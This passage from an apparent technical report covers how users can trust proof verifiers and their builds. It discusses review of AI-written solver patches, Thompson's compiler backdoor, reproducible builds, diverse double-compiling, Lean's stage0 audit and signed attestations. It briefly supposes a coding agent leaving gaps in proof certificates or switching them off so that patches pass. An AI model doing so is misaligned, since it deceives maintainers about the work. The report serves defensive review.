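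Salaün reported that Landlock's tests run 91.1 percent of its 2,152 lines, far higher coverage than the random tests of Z3 and cvc5 achieved. But high coverage could not have revealed this gap, because the code needed to close it did not exist. Landlock is small enough to read, but it depends on the rest of Linux to call it at the right moments, and the fix had to add a new place where Linux calls it.

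To close the gap, users need both an upgraded Linux and a version of landrun that enables the new restriction, because it applies only when a sandboxing tool enables it. Until then, the cruder block on all Unix sockets provides a second barrier. Users can also build the untrusted files on another machine and give Comparator the finished result, so that Comparator never runs the build or relies on landrun to contain it.

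### Which patches can be easier to merge

If users checked a certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer, a bad patch to a solver's search could waste their time but not give them a false proof. Maintainers could then accept AI-written improvements to the search after ordinary tests and review. The strictest rules would apply to the checker, the code that reads its input, and the list of reasoning steps it accepts.

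Such a project would also need a new rule that no patch may reduce the number of answers with complete certificates. A coding agent that can't work out how to justify a step may leave a hole in the certificate or switch certificates off for some formulas. Maintainers should run a fixed set of queries before and after each patch, and reject the patch if the number falls. They should also compare running times, because certificates don't expose bugs that make a solver slow or unable to finish. Cebeci and colleagues traced 6 of 11 queries with unpredictable results to such bugs in Z3, and diagnosing each query took several days.

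For now, most users of Dafny, F\* and Verus check no certificates, so a patch to Z3's solving code can lead them to accept a false proof. Such a patch deserves the same review as a patch to a proof kernel, along with random tests of the feature it changes. Currently, Copilot's changes to Z3's solving code reach users with no named reviewer in the commit record. This practice would be much easier to defend if those users checked certificates.

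cvc5 offers a way to make the change gradually. Since version 1.3.0, users have been able to build it in a "safe mode" that blocks features which are not robust or do not fully support certificates. Maintainers could keep new AI-written features out of this mode until their certificates are complete and somebody has tested them thoroughly. Users who need proofs would then have a smaller solver to trust, and researchers could still try everything else.

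A sandbox project has no equivalent of safe mode for code that every confined program depends on. Two people who understand the code should approve each patch to it, whoever wrote the patch. As with proof kernels, a patch that only adds a restriction is safer, because it usually does no worse than stop some legitimate program from working. Patches that grant new access, or change how the sandbox calculates what a program may reach, need the closest review and a second barrier that does not share their code.

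## How can users know that the program they run matches the reviewed source?

Reviews and proofs like con-leche's cover source code, but most users download and run compiled programs. Anyone who controls the compiler, the build server or the download site can alter the program without changing its source.

### A change that appears in no source file

Of the ways a program can differ from its reviewed source, a compromised compiler is the hardest to detect. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a compiler can carry a change that does not appear in its source. Developers usually write a C compiler in C, so they need an old version of the compiler to build a new one.

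Thompson began with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, a character with the code number 11. To add this symbol to a compiler, a developer first writes a line with the number in it. Once that version works, the developer can define the symbol in terms of itself:

```
if (c == 'v') return 11;      /* first version */
if (c == 'v') return '\v';    /* all later versions */
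```

The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still produces it because each one gets the value from the compiler that built it.

A harmful change can persist in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that any copy of Unix's login program it compiled would accept a secret password. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so he could delete them from the source. Somebody who then read all the source code of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong. The equivalent for a proof checker would be a compiler that recognised the checker's kernel and left one check out of the machine code.

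Attackers used part of this idea in Induc, a virus that researchers found in 2009. It altered a library belonging to the Delphi compiler so that programs the compiler produced also carried the virus. There appears to be no public case of such an attack on a verifier.

### Building the same program twice

If a program's build is reproducible, anyone can compile the same source and compare the result with the download, bit by bit. Most builds need some work to become reproducible. Many tools write the current date into their output, and Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that tracks down such problems, lists the font editor FontForge as a source of files that vary with the time zone. Output can also vary because computers may list the files in a folder in different orders. McRae (2020), in *Reproducible builds progress report #3*, reported that Arch Linux had rebuilt large numbers of packages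 for this reason. Compilers may also record the name of the folder they worked in, so builds of the same source in different folders can differ.

Developers can supply a fixed date, sort the files and remove the folder names. Independent rebuilders can then check a distribution's packages:

1. The distribution publishes a package and a record of the exact tools that built it.
2. A rebuilder installs the same tools and compiles the source.
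3. The rebuilder calculates a fingerprint, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, for both the new package and the published one.
4. If the fingerprints match, the rebuilder signs a statement to confirm it.

The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer requests such statements from two rebuilders before it installs anything. It installs a package only if the rebuilders have reproduced both the package and everything it depends on.

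Debian's reproducibility figures are now high. Reproducible Builds runs test builds of the next version, Debian 14, while a separate service tries to reproduce the files that Debian ships. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* gives that service's results. Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* page covers official Arch packages.

| Software | Date | Identical when rebuilt |
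|---|---|---|
| Debian 14, test builds | June 2026 | 95.4% |
| Debian 14, shipped packages | May 2026 | Over 98% |
| Arch Linux | March 2025 | 86.3% |
| Nix, a package collection | 2024 | Up to 93% |
| Popular Python packages on PyPI | 2026 | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |

In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian had started to block new packages that can't be reproduced and updates that make existing packages unreproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up that exceptions could be requested.

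The PyPI figures come from *No Snake Oil*, a study of 12,180 releases by Jens Dietrich and colleagues, which Reproducible Builds summarised in July. With such a low rate, a mismatch is nearly useless as a warning, because most mismatches have innocent causes. Dietrich's team wrote a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, which raised the shares to 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds that used equivalent source. Users then have to trust the comparison tool as well. These findings matter to users of Z3 and cvc5 because PyPI distributes prebuilt copies of both.

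Programs also become harder to reproduce as they age. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the distributor F-Droid had once reproduced. They could build 83 percent, and 94 percent of those builds were identical to the originals, so about 78 percent of all the versions were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. A project that expects people to recheck a proof in ten years should archive the tools that built its checker as well as the source.

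### What rebuilding cannot catch

Rebuilding a program from its reviewed source does not detect a harmful change in that source. Everyone who rebuilt Lean 4.31.0 would have reproduced the Collatz bug, and their matching builds would have confirmed only that users had the kernel its developers wrote.

Rebuilders may also start from the wrong source. The xz backdoor relied partly on release files that differed from the public repository, so rebuilding from those files would have reproduced it. Yan Li and colleagues studied how to match the released source files of 2,984 Python packages to their repositories' history. Version labels seemed to work for about 85 percent of the packages. For the rest, an auditor who relied on labels would have had to examine more than 10 million commits. Li's team compared file contents instead and cut the total to under 65,000.

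Rebuilds will also match if they all use the same compromised compiler. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki, whose paper appears in Reproducible Builds' June report, propose recording which files a build reads so that outsiders can check whether it used the intended tools. This would reveal the use of an unexpected compiler, but it would not detect a hidden change in the expected one.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

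David A. Wheeler developed a method for that problem, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a user has the source code of compiler A and a compiled copy of A that may not match the source. The user also has compiler T, which other people wrote.

1. Compile A's source with the ready-made A, and make sure that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile A's source with T. The result, X, has different machine code from A, because T translates programs differently, but it should behave as A's source describes.
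3. Compile A's source with X to get Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, then X and A do the same thing, so they produce identical output and Y equals A. If A contains a hidden change that it copies into new versions of itself, Y will lack that change and differ from A. The method misses the change only if T contains a matching one. T can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates A's source correctly.

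For his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler used Intel's compiler to test the C compiler from GCC 3.0.4. The resulting compiler was identical to the original. He also tried the method on a Lisp compiler with a known planted change, and the comparison exposed the change.

Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, has since made it easier to find a suitable T. According to the February 2026 report from Reproducible Builds, pnut starts from readable source and runs in any standard Unix shell (the program that interprets typed commands). There are many independent shells, so an attacker would have to corrupt every shell a user might choose.

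Rocq benefits from similar work because it is written in OCaml, whose compiler compiles itself. In *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022), Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer used diverse double-compiling to show that OCaml 4.07 contained no hidden change of the kind Thompson described. OCaml has since reached version 5, so someone would have to extend the result to the version that builds today's Rocq.

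Bootstrapping projects try to avoid relying on a ready-made compiler. stage0 starts with tiny programs that people wrote by hand as numbers and uses them to build larger ones, up to a C compiler. In 2023 the Linux distribution GNU Guix announced that it could build more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte starting program, short enough for a patient person to check against the processor's manual. The process still needed a running Linux kernel, a ready-made interpreter to direct it, and a processor. Thompson warned that a well-hidden change in a processor's low-level code would be almost impossible to detect.

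A project can also prove that a particular piece of machine code matches its source. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein did this in 2013 for seL4's C code compiled with GCC. Their method would expose any harmful change introduced during compilation, whether accidental or deliberate. But it relied on SMT solvers, including Z3, so seL4's users could trust GCC less but had to trust the solvers.

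### How Lean builds itself

Lean's developers write the compiler and most of the front end in Lean, so they need a working Lean to build a new one. They keep an older version for this purpose in a folder called `stage0`, which has no connection with the bootstrapping project. It contains C files that an earlier Lean generated. The build guide from Lean describes the process:

1. A C compiler turns the files in `stage0` into an older Lean.
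2. That Lean compiles the current source to produce stage 1.
3. Stage 1 compiles the same source to produce stage 2, which then produces stage 3.

Stages 2 and 3 should be identical, so comparing them can reveal some accidental errors. The comparison would not reveal Thompson's kind of change, because a compiler that copies the change into its successors would still make both stages identical.

Nobody can usefully review thousands of lines of generated C each time the files change. Regenerating them from the source is safer, and as of September 2025 a bot did this for most of Lean's updates. Automated checks are supposed to label any pull request that makes its own changes to `stage0` and keep it out of the normal merge queue. However, some new features need such changes partway through, and an administrator can then merge the work by another route. These merges need the closest attention,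 and a second person could regenerate the files beforehand and compare them with the submitted versions.

On 30 March 2024, the day after Freund revealed the xz backdoor, Yury Kudryashov asked whether Lean had any protection against a self-copying change in the folder. The question appeared in *stage0*, a forum thread that Berman (2021) had started by asking what the folder was for. Henrik Böving answered that a bot or trusted contributors made most of the updates. He conceded that this would not stop a trusted contributor with bad intentions, which was what had happened in xz.

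Breitner then built a tool to audit the folder's history. It compiles the source with one version of `stage0` and checks whether the result matches the next version. Lean had accumulated 1,825 of these updates since November 2019, and many did not match at first, usually because developers had rearranged their changes after generating the files. Carneiro admitted that he sometimes didn't bother to regenerate the files after fixing a typo.

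By June 2024 Breitner could trace the current files back to 25 November 2020 in 1,088 steps. This is good evidence that nobody had slipped a lasting change into the generated files between those dates. It does not rule out harmful code in the 2020 files or in the ordinary source, which reviewers still have to read. When another user asked whether people could trust the audit, Breitner replied that anyone could delete his results and run it again. At about 15 minutes a step, a rerun would take one machine a little over 11 days.

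Accidental bugs can also go unnoticed in `stage0`. In April 2024 Siddharth Bhat, who was experimenting with changes to Lean's compiler, worried that an update might mask a bug. A faulty compiler in `stage0` could then build later stages that seemed correct. An AI-written patch to the compiler carries the same risk. Wheeler's method would be a good test, but it requires an independent second compiler, and Lean appears not to have one.

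Nanoda and con-ron would not be affected by such a fault because they are written in Rust. Rust's compiler also compiles itself, but people can build it starting from mrustc, a separate Rust compiler written in C++. The official kernel is mostly written in C++, but Lean's compiler compiles the front end that passes proofs to it.

### Ready-made programs and ready-made proofs

Few users build Lean themselves. Lean's *Supported Platforms* recommends elan, a program that downloads finished copies from GitHub. According to Lean's *Releasing a stable version*, a developer tags a version in the repository, automated jobs build it, and the developer then checks that the release has appeared. Lean's developers do not appear to have documented any signatures on the release files. Breitner's audit covers the generated C in the repository, so it would not help users detect tampering with the finished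 program on the build server. An independent rebuild of the release would help them detect it.

Users of other verifiers can install them in several ways. Many install Rocq through opam, OCaml's package manager, which downloads the source, checks its fingerprint and compiles it on the user's machine. Debian builds its own packages of Rocq and Z3, and its new reproducibility rule applies to them. But a successful rebuild of Debian's Z3 is not evidence about the copies on PyPI or GitHub, because each comes from a different build. Users have to look up the signatures and rebuilds for the particular copy they install.

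Most Lean users also download compiled proofs from a server, because compiling Mathlib themselves takes a long time. The project's automated jobs produce these files when somebody pushes changes to a branch of the repository, according to an error message quoted in *Another Mathlib cache download problem* (Kantor, 2024). *Systematically transferring cache builds to S3 bucket* (Jiang, 2025) noted that Microsoft's Azure service hosted them. The download command finds each file by a fingerprint of its source, so a matching fingerprint does not show that the compiled contents are right.

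A tampered file could contain a false theorem or an altered definition. It could also attack Lean itself, because Lean loads compiled files straight into memory and follows the memory addresses in them. For this reason, `Comparator` generally avoids loading such files directly. Lean's documentation says users may download a Mathlib cache before running `Comparator` if they trust that nobody has changed the definitions.

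An external checker would catch a false theorem in the cache but not an altered definition. To rule out altered definitions, users can compile Mathlib from source or compare their exported files with those of people who have compiled it. The volunteers who compared their exports of Alpöge's Riemann proof had in effect made a reproducible build of it.

### What a signed build record proves

A signed build record, also called an attestation, links a file to the source and the automated job that produced it. SLSA, a widely used security framework, defines levels for these records. Level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from affecting one another or reaching the signing key.

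Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign software without guarding a secret key for years. It issues a certificate that expires within minutes and is tied to an account or an automated job, then records the signature in a public log, where others can see if somebody has misused an identity. GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024) describes how to add such signed records to an automated build with a few lines of configuration. *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) reports that GitHub's command-line tool now checks by default for build provenance, the record of which job made a file.

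Weblate's *Release artifacts and verification* describes the separate records that a translation project keeps for its releases. One record links a release to a commit and to the fingerprints of its files. Others cover how the project built the files and who published them on PyPI. A user who checks only the publishing record learns which project uploaded a file, but not whether the file came from the reviewed source.

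Malicious software can have valid signatures. trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* describes a 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. An attacker's pull request triggered an automated job that left a tampered file in a shared cache, and the project's release job later used it. Within minutes, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages were available, all signed with the project's identity, although no maintainer had pushed any code. GitHub has since stopped low-trust jobs from writing to that cache, as trackr.live reports in another post. A verifier project should go further and build its releases from scratch, without files from other jobs.

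Independent rebuilds would have helped here, because a rebuilder without the tampered file would have got a different result. Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz make the same argument for DevGuard, a security tool they build on both GitHub and a German government platform. They compare the fingerprints of the two builds, which they consider stronger protection against tampering than a signed record alone. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus propose a more experimental method, which Reproducible Builds described in February. They run the compiler in a system that produces a cryptographic proof that this compiler turned this source into this program. Users can check the proof without rebuilding the program, but they still have to trust the compiler.

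| What went wrong | Independent rebuilds | Diverse double-compiling | Signed build record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody replaced the file on the download site | Detect it | No help | Detects it |
| An attacker tampered with the build server | Detect it if the rebuilders use clean machines | No help | May carry a valid signature |
| The release source differs from the repository | Detect it if rebuilders start from the repository | No help | Detects it if the user checks the commit |
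| The compiler contains a hidden change | Miss it if everyone uses that compiler | Detects it | No help |
| The reviewed source contains a harmful change | No help | No help | No help |

None of these methods can show whether an AI wrote the code. A build record for Z3 could identify the commit that GitHub's servers compiled, and the commit could list Copilot's account or Bjorner's. But if a developer commits a model's code under their own name, the signatures will still be valid and won't reveal that a model wrote it.

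Users who rely on records of origin also depend more on build and release scripts, which three of Copilot's ten July commits to Z3 changed. These scripts determine the source files and compiler settings, so a harmful change to them can weaken a verifier without altering its solving code. The build service would still sign the result, and rebuilders who ran the same script would reproduce it exactly. Patches to the parts of a release script that set source files or compiler settings therefore need the same review as patches to the kernel.
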